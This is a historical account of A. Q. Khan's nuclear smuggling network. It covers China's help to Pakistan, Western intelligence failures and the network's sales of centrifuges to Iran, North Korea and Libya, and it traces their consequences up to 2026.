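Khan said that he traded centrifuge knowledge with China almost as soon as he had a laboratory. In an account that the Washington Post published in 2009 and the Deccan Herald summarized, he described going to Beijing for Mao Zedong's funeral in September 1976 and spending several days telling three senior nuclear officials how European-designed centrifuges could help China's lagging enrichment program. Chinese experts later came to study at his laboratory, and Pakistanis went to Hanzhong to help build a centrifuge plant. In return, China supplied uranium hexafluoride, according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009). If Khan's dates are right, he was passing on European technology nine months after he left FDO, with his government's approval.

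Khan also said that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a basic weapon design and enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. According to Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts*, Hans Kristensen, a nuclear analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, said he knew of no other case of a nuclear-armed state giving highly enriched uranium to a non-nuclear country for military use. If the transfer happened, Pakistan had the material for a weapon before Kahuta could produce it.

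Khan had an interest in showing that governments had approved his dealings, but American records support parts of his story. CIA papers describe a verbal Chinese promise in 1974 to help Pakistan develop a "nuclear blast" capability, and a more conditional commitment in 1976 to provide weapons technology. They also raise the possibility that China had handed over a "fairly comprehensive package" of proven design information. According to Joyce Battle's *India and Pakistan*, the State Department concluded in June 1983 that the two countries had cooperated on producing fissile material and possibly on weapon design. These records, together with a Chinese design later found in Libya, make a fairly strong case that China helped with the design. The claim that China also gave Pakistan uranium depends much more on Khan's word.

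### The rivalry with Munir Khan

Many Pakistanis called Khan the father of their bomb, a title he actively encouraged. His claim to it rests on the uranium enriched at Kahuta. The Atomic Energy Commission had planned to get plutonium from a plant that France agreed to supply, but France withdrew in 1978 and the site remained an empty shell for decades. Kahuta gave Pakistan a source of bomb material that did not depend on the French plant.

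But Khan never officially headed the whole nuclear program, according to the Nuclear Museum, and Laufer credits the Commission with developing Pakistan's first generation of weapons. Michael Krepon's *The Battle of the Khans* (2012) draws largely on *Eating Grass*, a history by the former Pakistani army officer Feroz Hassan Khan. In this account, Munir Khan quietly built up expertise in plutonium, solid-fuelled missiles and the weapons themselves, while A. Q. Khan publicized his rival's failings. Zia played them against each other, backing A. Q. Khan at first and Munir Khan later.

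The quarrel was still going on when Pakistan tested its weapons in May 1998, and both organizations asked to run the tests. The Commission's representative, Samar Mubarakmand, promised to be ready in ten days, and the army chief gave the Commission's team the job. A. Q. Khan protested until he and a few colleagues were allowed to attend. Mubarakmand later said that Khan had wanted to push the button, but that Muhammad Arshad, a junior member of the team, did it instead.

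Pakistan long honoured A. Q. Khan more than Munir Khan. It gave A. Q. Khan its highest civilian award in 1996 and again in 1999, but gave it to Munir Khan only in 2012, thirteen years after his death. By then A. Q. Khan's confession had made him an embarrassment, and the state had reasons to play down his part. Mubarakmand was not a neutral witness either. Still, both sides' accounts are consistent with KRL enriching the uranium and the Commission turning it into weapons. If so, "father of the bomb" overstates A. Q. Khan's role, though he was more than the showman his rivals describe.

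### What Western governments knew

Until 1978 American intelligence agencies expected Pakistan to use plutonium for a bomb. In a 1974 estimate, they judged it "highly unlikely" that any country could pursue a secret centrifuge program without the United States noticing some sign of it. On 26 April 1978, three weeks after Kahuta first enriched uranium, the CIA concluded in a study that even a very crude Pakistani device was probably many years away. The CIA does not consider enrichment in the declassified text of that study.

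Britain noticed first, through the inverter purchases. In July 1978 an anonymous source, believed to be the Israeli secret service, told a British MP about the Emerson shipment, according to WISE International. By October American officials were telling Congress of signs that Pakistan wanted its own centrifuges. William Burr (2019) notes in *Maintain Impediments* that it is still unclear when and how American officials learned of Khan's espionage.

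At first, Washington kept trying to improve relations with Pakistan despite the news. It had cut off development aid in 1977 over Pakistan's deal for a French plutonium plant, and wanted to restore the aid once the deal collapsed. In September 1978 the State Department prepared to assure Congress that Pakistan faced "enormous" problems in developing centrifuges. By December intelligence officials were warning that Pakistan's purchasing network was larger and more sophisticated than they had thought.

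In November 1978 Britain and the United States began asking other exporting countries to stop selling goods for Pakistan's enrichment program. The American appeal was the first of about 300 in three years, according to the National Security Archive (2011). Some governments were surprised to learn that Pakistan had a weapons program. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already made significant purchases there. Swedish officials worried about how to control goods that were not on the suppliers' list. American officials hoped at best to delay the program and make it more expensive.

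American officials also confronted Pakistan directly. On 24 January 1979 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, showed Zia satellite photographs of Kahuta. Hummel later said that Zia called the information absolutely ridiculous and offered to let American experts inspect any site they liked. Zia's foreign ministry then refused to let them in, saying that India refused inspections too. In March, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked Zia and his foreign minister to stop. Hummel told British and French diplomats that neither man had denied the effort to build a bomb and that both had refused to halt it.

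On 6 April 1979 the United States announced that it had suspended aid to Pakistan under the Symington amendment, a law that barred most aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without accepting safeguards. That June a State Department official, Robert Gallucci, drove to Kahuta and photographed the site. When guards challenged him, he told them he was on a picnic. His pictures shocked Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, who had no authority to act on them.

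The pressure had largely failed before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. By June 1979 the Carter administration had decided that its policy had "reached a dead end" and that it could no longer reverse the enrichment program. Officials turned to preventing Pakistan from testing a nuclear device or transferring technology to other countries. In November the American envoy Gerard Smith found little enthusiasm among European allies for a harder line.

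### After the invasion of Afghanistan

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 made Pakistan the main route for American aid to the resistance. Two weeks later, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being. Deng said that China opposed Pakistan's program and advised the Americans not to mention it to the Pakistanis.

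Carter offered Pakistan $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". The Reagan administration offered several billion dollars in military and economic aid, along with F-16 fighters, and Congress suspended the Symington amendment for Pakistan. The administration reasoned that a country confident of American support would feel less need for a bomb. It kept asking suppliers not to sell to Pakistan, but put little pressure on Zia himself.

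In July 1982 Reagan's envoy, Vernon Walters, told Zia that the United States had firm evidence that Pakistani agents were ordering weapon components abroad, despite Zia's assurances. Zia denied it, and Walters reported that he either did not know the facts or was a superb and patriotic liar. In November Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Reagan that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his word. Shultz also worried that Pakistan might pass nuclear technology to unstable Arab countries, a danger that CIA analysts had raised in 1979. U.S. officials were thinking of deals between governments, and for years they missed the business that Khan was starting.

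In 1984 Reagan warned Zia not to enrich uranium above 5%. By June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, was reporting that Pakistan had gone well past that level and had made enough material for at least one weapon. He wanted Reagan to make Zia choose between American aid and the enrichment program. In its briefing for the Pakistani prime minister's visit the next month, the State Department suggested only telling him that it would be hard to satisfy Congress.

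The Reagan administration had a legal reason not to look closely at Pakistan's program. Under the Pressler amendment of 1985, aid could continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. American customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez in July 1987 for trying to buy supplies for Kahuta, and a court convicted him that year, but Reagan again certified that Pakistan had no device. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015), an arms control official said that the State Department might have influenced the outcome of an earlier smuggling case, against Nazir Ahmed Vaid in 1984, to protect relations with Pakistan.

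Adelman's choice might not have worked. Hummel had argued in 1979 that only a security guarantee against India would persuade Pakistan to stop, and officials at the time thought no approach was likely to succeed. But by the mid-1980s the United States had far more aid to withhold than in late 1978, when it was discussing less than $120 million in economic and food aid. It was also supplying advanced aircraft, and it never seriously threatened to cut off either. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no bomb, and the aid ended.

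## Sales to Iran and North Korea, 1984–2002

Khan's network had been selling centrifuge technology for more than three years when the United States ended its aid to Pakistan in October 1990. Its first known customer was Iran, which bought drawings and parts of a centrifuge in 1987. North Korea followed in the 1990s. Khan also offered help to Iraq, and probably to several other countries that did not buy.

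### How the buyers became sellers

Daniel Salisbury writes in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) that Khan essentially turned the network that supplied Pakistan into one that sold to other countries. Khan did not need a new organization, because the middlemen who had found European parts for Kahuta could find the same parts for other buyers. They already knew which firms would sell and what to tell customs.

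Khan's foreign partners also wanted the work, and Albright and Hinderstein think he began exporting partly to give them more business. That is plausible for the late 1980s, when Kahuta was already running and Pakistani engineers had learned to make some of the equipment themselves.

One of the middlemen, B. S. A. Tahir, was a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. He took over his family's company when his father died in 1985, and won contracts to sell air conditioning to KRL. Through this work he met Khan and Khan's European suppliers. Tahir later described the network to the Malaysian police as loose, with no rigid hierarchy and no head, according to a summary published by the country's Inspector General of Police (2004). He was under investigation at the time, so he had reason to make the business sound informal. Albright and Hinderstein report that others identified him as the network's chief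 organizer and "money man".

Dubai suited the trade because dealers could store and repackage goods there with little supervision. Shippers sending a container from Europe to Dubai did not have to show where it would go next. Khan visited often and used an apartment in the city as a guesthouse.

Pakistan also had surplus centrifuges, because it retired older machines as it moved from the P-1 to the P-2. Albright and Hinderstein write that the 500 P-1s sent to Iran in the mid-1990s were either retired Pakistani machines or new ones that the network had ordered. But the surplus can't explain how the sales started, because in 1987 Iran received mostly documents, which Khan could copy without giving up the originals.

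Albright and Hinderstein attribute three motives to Khan: money, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology. They suggest that the technical papers KRL began publishing in 1987 may also have served as advertising. Pan-Islamism does not explain his choice of customers well. Iran was at war with Iraq when it bought from him in 1987, he offered to help Iraq in 1990, and North Korea is not a Muslim country. The other two motives fit every customer, but they are hard to tell apart because the governments the West most wanted to keep from getting centrifuges were also the most likely to need a black market.

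### Iran's first purchase

Iran's 1979 revolution ended about $10 billion worth of nuclear contracts with Western companies. In the mid-1980s Iran looked for new partners in Europe, Argentina and elsewhere, mostly without success. Iranian officials told the IAEA that they then decided to buy enrichment technology on the black market. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) is the IAEA's fullest account of the purchases that followed.

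Tahir said that Heinz Mebus, a German engineer, took part in talks between Khan and Iran about centrifuge designs in 1984 or 1985, but Iran's own list of meetings starts in 1986. On 28 February 1987 the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran wrote to the prime minister about acquiring centrifuges and asked for full confidentiality. The prime minister gave his approval five days later.

The only surviving record of the offer that year is a single handwritten page, which Iran showed to inspectors in January 2005. The IAEA never identified who wrote it. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2005), the offer covered a disassembled sample centrifuge, plans for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. By the rule of thumb for P-1s, a plant of that size could produce enough material for about one bomb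 a year. Iran said it took only drawings and some components of one or two centrifuges. The journalist Gordon Corera writes in *The nuclear shopping-mall* that the deal was made in a Dubai hotel room for about $3 million.

The page also included an offer of equipment for turning uranium into metal, which is a step towards a weapon. Iran said it never took the equipment, but it had a 15-page document on the subject, which it said the network had supplied without being asked. By late 2007 inspectors had seen no sign that Iran had done the work the document describes. Pakistan told the IAEA that Khan denied giving Iran any weapon designs. Both governments could be telling the truth, since instructions for working uranium metal are not a weapon design.

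Iran said that for the next six years it assigned only three researchers to the P-1 and did not ask the network for help, although the researchers ran into technical problems. The IAEA judged this account "not inconsistent" with its own findings but did not confirm it. In 2005 its inspectors were still trying to understand why the network had delivered similar P-1 drawings to Iran again around 1994.

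### The second deal

Iran said that the network made the next approach. By its account, someone from the network offered documents and parts for 500 centrifuges to an employee of an Iranian company that bought computers for the state planning organization. The head of the planning organization reported the offer, and Iran's atomic energy organization accepted it in 1993. Iran had no written record of the offer. Members of the network gave a different account, and in 2007 the IAEA still could not confirm which side had approached the other. If Iran made the approach, it was probably looking for centrifuges during the years when it claimed to have had no contact.

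Iran also had to correct its account of when its officials met the middlemen. It first told inspectors October 1994, but shipping papers showed parts arriving from January of that year. Iran then checked one official's passport and reported that he had made two trips in the second half of 1993. Inspectors later saw stamps that appeared to support this.

Tahir described a simpler transaction. He said Khan asked him in 1994 or 1995 to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran, and he forwarded them from Dubai on an Iranian company's ship. He said an Iranian paid the equivalent of about $3 million in dirhams, and the cash was brought in two briefcases and taken to Khan's guesthouse. If the containers held all 500 machines, the price was about $6,000 per machine.

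These accounts conflict in several places:

- Tahir described two containers, but Iran's shipping papers show four shipments in 1994 and 1995. He may have handled only some of them.
- Tahir linked the $3 million to the containers, and Corera links the same sum to the designs sold in 1987. Iran may have paid it twice, or one of the two may have attached it to the wrong deal. Tahir said that he was not yet involved in 1987.
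- The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of what Iran received. Tahir recalled that Libya first approached Khan in 1997, by which time Iran already had the goods.

There is physical evidence that at least some of the centrifuges were second-hand. Inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium (HEU) in Iran that did not match any material it had declared. Iran blamed contaminated imports, which would point to used parts because newly made ones should not have carried HEU. In May 2005 another country, which the IAEA did not name, gave the agency centrifuge components for comparison, and tests on them tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the HEU.

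Iran got poor value from the network. Its officials met the middlemen up to ten times between 1996 and 1999 to complain about bad parts and ask technical questions, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2005). The network tried to make up for the bad parts by giving Iran a full set of P-2 drawings at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. Members of the network confirmed this to inspectors. But Iran insisted in 2005 that it never discussed the P-2 with the middlemen between 1996 and 1999. It had earlier dated the drawings to about 1995, and it did not explain the change.

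Iran's use of the P-2 drawings is also disputed. Iran said it did no work on them until 2002 because it lacked the skill to build the machine and was still struggling with the P-1. In 2005 the IAEA doubted this, because the contractor who took up the design in 2002 had modified it soon after first seeing the drawings. He later tried to buy tens of thousands of magnets for the machine, but his suppliers cancelled the orders. One member of the network said that Iran had received P-2 components before 2002, but the Arms Control Association notes that the IAEA could not corroborate this. By late 2007 inspectors had no credible evidence of such a purchase.

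### From the P-1 to Iran's program in 2026

Iran said that it first tested P-1s successfully at the end of the 1990s, about twelve years after buying the drawings. Khan's laboratory had enriched its first uranium within two years. Iran was slower partly because it had less skill and partly because it had put so few people on the project. In 1999 and 2002 it tested centrifuges with uranium gas at an undeclared workshop, which broke its safeguards agreement. It also built a large plant at Natanz, which an Iranian opposition group exposed in 2002.

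Iran calls its version of the P-1 the IR-1. Corera writes that a British inspector who had worked for Urenco in the early 1970s found the Iranian machines identical to the ones he remembered, down to the tolerances of the parts. By November 2007 Natanz had 18 cascades of 164 machines, nearly 3,000 in all, but the plant was still processing less uranium than inspectors expected from its design.

Iran based its IR-2 centrifuge on the P-2 drawings but changed the design because it could not easily make one part of the Pakistani machine (Institute for Science and International Security, 2008). Salisbury (2023) counted at least ten models that Iran had developed over four generations. The later models therefore reflect a good deal of Iranian engineering as well as Khan's drawings.

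In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

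They cannot account for Iran's uranium either. The IAEA's last estimate, from the day the bombing started, was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can't establish how much there is now or where it is. In March 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said he believed much of this uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. Uranium at 60% needs very little further enrichment to reach 90%. Of the 993 unwanted atoms in every 1,000 of natural uranium, Iran has already removed all but about five, and it would need to remove about four of those.

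A second war began in late February 2026 with heavy American and Israeli strikes. In June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal, and Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) describes the nuclear program as a main obstacle to a permanent deal. Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, according to US officials who read the draft to reporters, as AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports. The two countries soon attacked each other again, then agreed to halt the attacks and resume talks, a US official said in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*.

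*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the IAEA. Inspectors had not been inside the bombed sites for 17 months. As far as outsiders can tell, Iran has lost most of the centrifuges that descended from Khan's sales. It may still have the uranium they enriched, and the strikes could not erase what its engineers had learned since 1987.

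### Missiles and centrifuges in North Korea

Khan's dealings with North Korea grew out of Pakistan's missile program. Pakistan wanted a missile that could carry a nuclear weapon to Indian cities, but China was reluctant to defy Western pressure by selling its own, so Pakistan began to cooperate with North Korea in 1992. KRL, which worked on missiles as well as centrifuges, built the Ghauri missile with North Korean help. Laufer's chronology lists at least 13 visits by Khan to North Korea.

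Estimates of what Khan supplied to North Korea vary. In 2005 Albright and Hinderstein found strong evidence that the country had received at least centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of suppliers. Salisbury writes that Khan delivered about two dozen centrifuges, along with measuring equipment, around 2000. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when Khan confessed, had already given a similar number in his memoirs. Although Musharraf had good reason to blame Khan rather than the state, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much Khan had sold.

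Many American officials and analysts suspected that Pakistan, short of money, traded centrifuges to North Korea for missiles. The theory is reasonable because one laboratory ran both programs and the CIA reportedly tracked cargo flights between the two countries. But a missile deal alone would explain the flights and Khan's visits. The dates also fit the theory poorly, since the centrifuges reportedly arrived about eight years after the missile cooperation began.

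North Korea may instead have bought at least some of the technology with bribes, if a letter that Khan gave to the British journalist Simon Henderson is genuine. The letter carries the name of a senior North Korean official, Jon Byong Ho, and describes payments to Pakistani officers. The Washington Post published the story in 2011. Pakistani officials called the letter a forgery, and Khan stood to gain from any document that spread the blame.

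For years it was unclear whether North Korea had an enrichment program. Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea’s uranium* collects two decades of argument about it. In 2004 the journalist Selig Harrison argued that American assessments were exaggerated, and in 2007 two senior US officials admitted that their intelligence was sketchy. North Korea settled the matter in November 2010, when it invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, to its nuclear complex at Yongbyon. He saw a modern hall with about 2,000 centrifuges.

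Even if all two dozen centrifuges were P-2s, they would have needed about forty years to produce enough material for one bomb, so their value was as samples to copy. To fill the hall that Hecker saw, North Korea had to make or buy around 200,000 components. Salisbury notes that it relied heavily on its own purchasing abroad, using methods that Khan had refined for Pakistan.

North Korea probably built an enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, before the one at Yongbyon. Satellite images show it already under construction in 2002, according to *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?* (Lewis and Lair, 2025), though outside researchers did not publicly identify it until 2018. The early date suggests either that North Korea was planning for thousands of centrifuges within about two years of receiving Khan's samples, or that his help began earlier than reported.

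The latest public estimates come from Lair (2026), in *Keeping up with the Kangs*, written with John Ford and Jeffrey Lewis:

| Site | Building finished | Estimated centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Kangson, main hall | April 2003 | 3,936 |
| Yongbyon, original plant, first hall | June 2010 | 1,968 |
| Yongbyon, original plant, second hall | July 2013 | 2,624 |
| Yongbyon, original plant, third hall | May 2022 | 1,968 |
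| Kangson, annex | March 2024 | 1,968 |
| Yongbyon, second plant | June 2026 | 4,592 |
| Yongbyon, original plant, fourth hall | not yet | 1,968 |
| Total | | 19,024 |

The unfinished hall appears to be an L-shaped addition that workers started in September 2026. Lair and his colleagues think it is probably for centrifuges because it has an open floor, but they have not seen inside. Without this hall, the total is about 17,000 centrifuges. If these perform like P-2s and run steadily, they could produce material for about 17 bombs a year.

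That is an estimate of capacity, and nobody outside North Korea has measured the output. Every figure in the table implies 164 machines per cascade, the same as at Natanz, which might reflect a shared Pakistani design or just an assumption by the analysts. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so it relies on satellite images and photographs in North Korean state media, such as those of Kim Jong Un's visit to the second Yongbyon plant in June. From these it concluded that the new building could hold up to 28 cascades and that the Kangson annex began operating in January, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

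### The offers that failed

Khan offered Iraq help with centrifuges and weapon design in late 1990, shortly after it had seized Kuwait and the United Nations had imposed an embargo. Iraqi nuclear officials suspected a sting because Pakistan was an American ally. Still, according to Albright and Hinderstein, they cautiously asked for a sample of what Khan could provide.

War broke out in January 1991. When IAEA inspectors discovered the offer in the mid-1990s, the Iraqis said they had received nothing. They would have said so in any case, but the timing makes the denial believable, since they had only a few months before the war to test a seller they did not trust. Iraq also needed Khan less than Iran did because it already had its German engineers.

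Suspicion was reasonable, because a government buying nuclear technology in secret can't easily check whether the seller is genuine and can't sue if the goods are bad. Iran trusted the network enough to pay it, and then complained for years about the parts.

The evidence on other countries is weaker. Albright and Hinderstein write that Egypt is thought to have turned Khan down, and that Pakistani investigators reportedly found an offer to Syria that led to no deliveries. Saudi Arabia may also have received an offer. Khan's visit to Afghanistan raised suspicions that he or his partners had offered help to al-Qaeda, but the visit alone is weak evidence, since he travelled to 18 countries between 1997 and 2003.

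In 2011 the analyst Joshua Pollack named India as the network's fourth customer. India would be a strange customer for Khan, who had offered his services to Pakistan after India's first nuclear test. But his middlemen didn't share that loyalty and could have sold to India without telling him. The list of buyers may still be incomplete. According to Corera, intelligence agencies listening to Khan's associates towards the end of the network's operation heard them discuss a new deal.

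## Libya's order for a complete program, 1984–2003

Iran and North Korea bought drawings, parts and sample machines from Khan's network and built their own plants, but Libya wanted the network to deliver a complete plant. It ordered 10,000 centrifuges and all the equipment to run them. Albright and Hinderstein say that supplying such a plant is normally a job for governments or large corporations.

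The fullest history of the program is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Libya had few documents to show the agency's inspectors, so they relied heavily on interviews with members of the network. The agency called a Libyan statement "consistent" if it fitted everything else the agency knew, and "not inconsistent" if the agency could not confirm it but had no credible evidence against it. Libya's account of its centrifuge work before 1995 was rated only "not inconsistent".

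### The first approaches, 1984–1991

Libya had pursued nuclear weapons since 1970, according to *Giving Up on the Bomb*, a Wilson Center article by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. In the early 1980s a European expert began developing a centrifuge with Libyan technicians. The expert stayed until 1992, and by Libya's account the team never got a centrifuge to work.

In January 1984 Khan met a senior Libyan official, explained what an enrichment program would require and offered to sell Libya the technology. The Libyans turned him down because they thought the project too demanding for their industry and their few trained people.

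Libyan officials talked to Khan again in late 1989 and in January 1991, and this time they agreed to buy P-1 centrifuge technology. (In its reports on Libya, the IAEA calls the P-1 the L-1 and the P-2 the L-2.) The network delivered some drawings and components in January 1991 but no complete centrifuge, and the Libyans felt they had overpaid. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya, which kept it from carrying out the rest of the deal. Much of the equipment it had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

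Iranian scientists told the IAEA that some of that equipment went to Iran. Tahir dated Libya's first approach to 1997, but he may not have known about the earlier deal.

Libya left these early contacts out of the history it gave inspectors in December 2003. It admitted them in 2007 and 2008, after members of the network had told the IAEA about them. Crail notes in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the omissions did not suggest Libya was trying to keep a weapons capability. But they are a reason to be cautious about Libyan statements that nobody else can confirm.

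### Small cascades that Libya never finished

In July 1995 Libya decided to "reinvigorate" its program and contacted the network again. Tahir said that he and Khan met Mohamad Matuq Mohamad, who ran the Libyan program, in Istanbul in 1997. Further meetings followed in Casablanca and Dubai.

That year the network sent Libya 20 assembled P-1s and most of the parts for 200 more. The parts did not include rotors (the tubes that spin inside the machine) or magnets, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004). Some of the equipment was second-hand. At least one casing had been in use in the supplier country, evidently Pakistan, until 1987.

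Libya said it had successfully tested a single P-1 centrifuge by October 2000. It then began installing three small cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. In April 2002, with none of them complete, it moved the equipment to another site for secrecy. The cascades needed 92 centrifuges in all, far more than the 20 that had been assembled. Libya said it never put uranium into any of its centrifuges.

### An order for 10,000 machines

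In September 2000 the network delivered two sample P-2s. Libya then ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000. It also wanted the systems that feed gas into the centrifuges and collect it afterwards, along with pipes, vacuum equipment and electrical drives.

The network divided production of the million or so centrifuge parts among roughly half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, choosing each for the kind of part it could make. The IAEA listed companies or people in 13 countries who helped make or ship the goods: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

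| Source | Intended contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Sample centrifuges | 20 P-1s and two P-2s reached Libya |
| SCOPE, Malaysia | Fixed metal parts, about 15% of all components | Four consignments left for Dubai |
| Workshops in Turkey | Motors, power supplies and magnets | Many parts reached Libya |
| Tradefin, South Africa | Pipework and gas-handling system | Complete, but never left South Africa |
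| Tradefin, South Africa | Rotors | Abandoned |
| Workshop 1001, Libya | Spare parts and extra centrifuges | Machine tools arrived |

Most of the goods went through Dubai, some more than once, and the workshops shipped them there with false statements about who would use them. Tahir coordinated the manufacturing and much of the shipping. Dividing the work among workshops meant a supplier might see only a small part of the machine.

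### What the Malaysian factory knew

Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, had about 30 permanent staff and made metal parts for vehicles and other machinery at Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. Tahir, whose wife was Malaysian, had first planned to make the centrifuge parts in Turkey. In 2001 he offered the business to SCOPE instead and described it as oil and gas work for a customer in Dubai. Most public information about the factory comes from the report that Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) issued after questioning Tahir.

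SCOPE hired Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, as a full-time consultant in April 2002 on Tahir's recommendation. Tinner's father had allegedly dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Whenever the staff finished a component, Tinner took the drawings back, reportedly to protect trade secrets. Staff also said he erased the technical drawings from the factory's computer. He left in October 2003, taking the hard disk from his work computer and his own personnel file. His colleagues had thought he was conscientious and suspected nothing.

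The order gave them little reason for suspicion. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, and the metal was not on any control list. The job was worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million at the time). Factory records list 14 types of component, none of them a rotating part. A centrifuge has about a hundred types, so this roughly matches Albright and Hinderstein's figure of 15%.

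In October 2003, the United States and its allies seized a Libya-bound cargo that included about 25,000 of SCOPE's parts. The police showed photographs of them to specialists at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute, who could not confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The licensing board explained that such parts could fit many industrial or household machines, and that nobody could identify the device without seeing much more of it. The missing rotor would have been a much better clue than the casings, clamps and spacers. The police concluded that investigators had to know about the network before they could tell what the parts were for.

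The police also concluded that SCOPE's managers had known nothing and had broken no law. That finding was convenient, since the prime minister's son co-owned the company, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006). The police were defensive elsewhere in their report too, stressing how small the factory was and how many of the middlemen were European. But Albright and Hinderstein also thought the owners seemed unaware of the network. Tinner's care in removing the drawings supports this, because he would have had less need to hide them from people who already knew what they were for.

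### What the South Africans knew

The engineers in South Africa knew much more. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reconstructs the deal from police statements and court papers. At a dinner in Dubai in late 1999, Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, who ran an engineering firm near Johannesburg, to find a company that could build "certain pipe work systems", which he said were for a refinery. Wisser later told police he could not quite believe this. But he was going through an expensive divorce, and Tahir was offering a $1 million commission.

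Wisser took the job to Johan Meyer, an old acquaintance who owned Tradefin Engineering. Meyer had worked on South Africa's own enrichment program in the 1980s, before the country gave up its nuclear weapons. Tahir refused to meet Meyer and dealt with him through Wisser. The drawings from Pakistan formed a half-metre stack that Meyer called "the beast", and they were so poor that he complained about them. Wisser lent him an engineer, Daniel Geiges, to improve them.

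By May 2003 Tradefin had assembled and tested a two-storey steel system for moving uranium gas through the centrifuges. Two visitors who said they were Egyptian spent a week inspecting it. Meyer gave them a list of questions, including one about who would receive the system, and they did not answer. He then received another payment and told Wisser it had come from Libya. His workers took the system apart and packed it into 11 containers in the order it would be reassembled.

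Meyer admitted in a sworn statement that he had known the system was for a nuclear plant, but his lawyer said he had not known which country would get it. Wisser and Geiges at first said they thought they were building a water purification plant. According to Deutsche Welle, however, they soon realized that the drawings showed an enrichment plant, and Wisser said he believed the customer was Pakistan. He had reason to think so, because he had supplied Pakistan's program in 1995. He later pleaded guilty to that and to supplying Libya's program, according to South Africa's National Prosecuting Authority (2007).

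Accounts of the system's size differ. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2004 that it could serve 1,000 centrifuges, while the South African charge sheet gave 5,832. Dawn's *Briton accused of helping Libya build N bomb* reports that a prosecutor at a trial in Germany described the whole Libyan plant as having more than 11,000. For Tradefin's part of the plant, the charge sheet is probably the best source, because prosecutors had held the drawings for more than a year. Its figure is also close to Libya's original order of 5,000 machines, and Tradefin had started work before Libya doubled that order.

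The South Africans planned to export the system through Mozambique, using a fake contract for water treatment plants in Jordan. After the seizure at sea, Wisser told Meyer to melt the system down. Meyer didn't, because he regarded it as a work of art, according to his lawyer. Police found the containers holding it in his factory in September 2004.

### Workshop 1001 and the missing rotors

Tradefin was also supposed to make the rotors. A company in Dubai sent it a specialized lathe in late 2000, but Meyer could not get the steel he needed and returned the machine in December 2001. American investigators later found it in Libya.

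The Los Angeles Times reported that the network then turned to the Malaysian factory. But the Malaysian police said SCOPE lacked both the equipment and the knowledge to make rotating parts. Neither account identifies anybody who made P-2 rotors for Libya.

Libya may have had to make some centrifuge parts itself. Its order included a manufacturing centre, code-named Workshop 1001, which it set up at Janzour, near Tripoli. The network had planned this as a place to replace broken centrifuges and build more once it had delivered the first 10,000. Albright and Hinderstein think Libya may later have intended it to make parts that the network could not supply. Tahir also described it as a workshop for components that Libya could not get abroad.

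Most of the machine tools came from or through Spain and Italy. Tahir said that Peter Griffin, a British businessman, planned the workshop and twice arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians to attend lathe courses in Spain. Griffin has denied any dealings with Libya. If the workshop was meant to take over production of the rotors, the most difficult part of the centrifuge, Libya was planning to make them in a factory with no record of doing so.

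### What Libya had at the end of 2003

P-2 components began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002. The components were still in unopened boxes when inspectors examined them in January 2004. They included no rotating parts, so Libya could not have assembled a working P-2 from them. Its only complete P-2s were the two samples.

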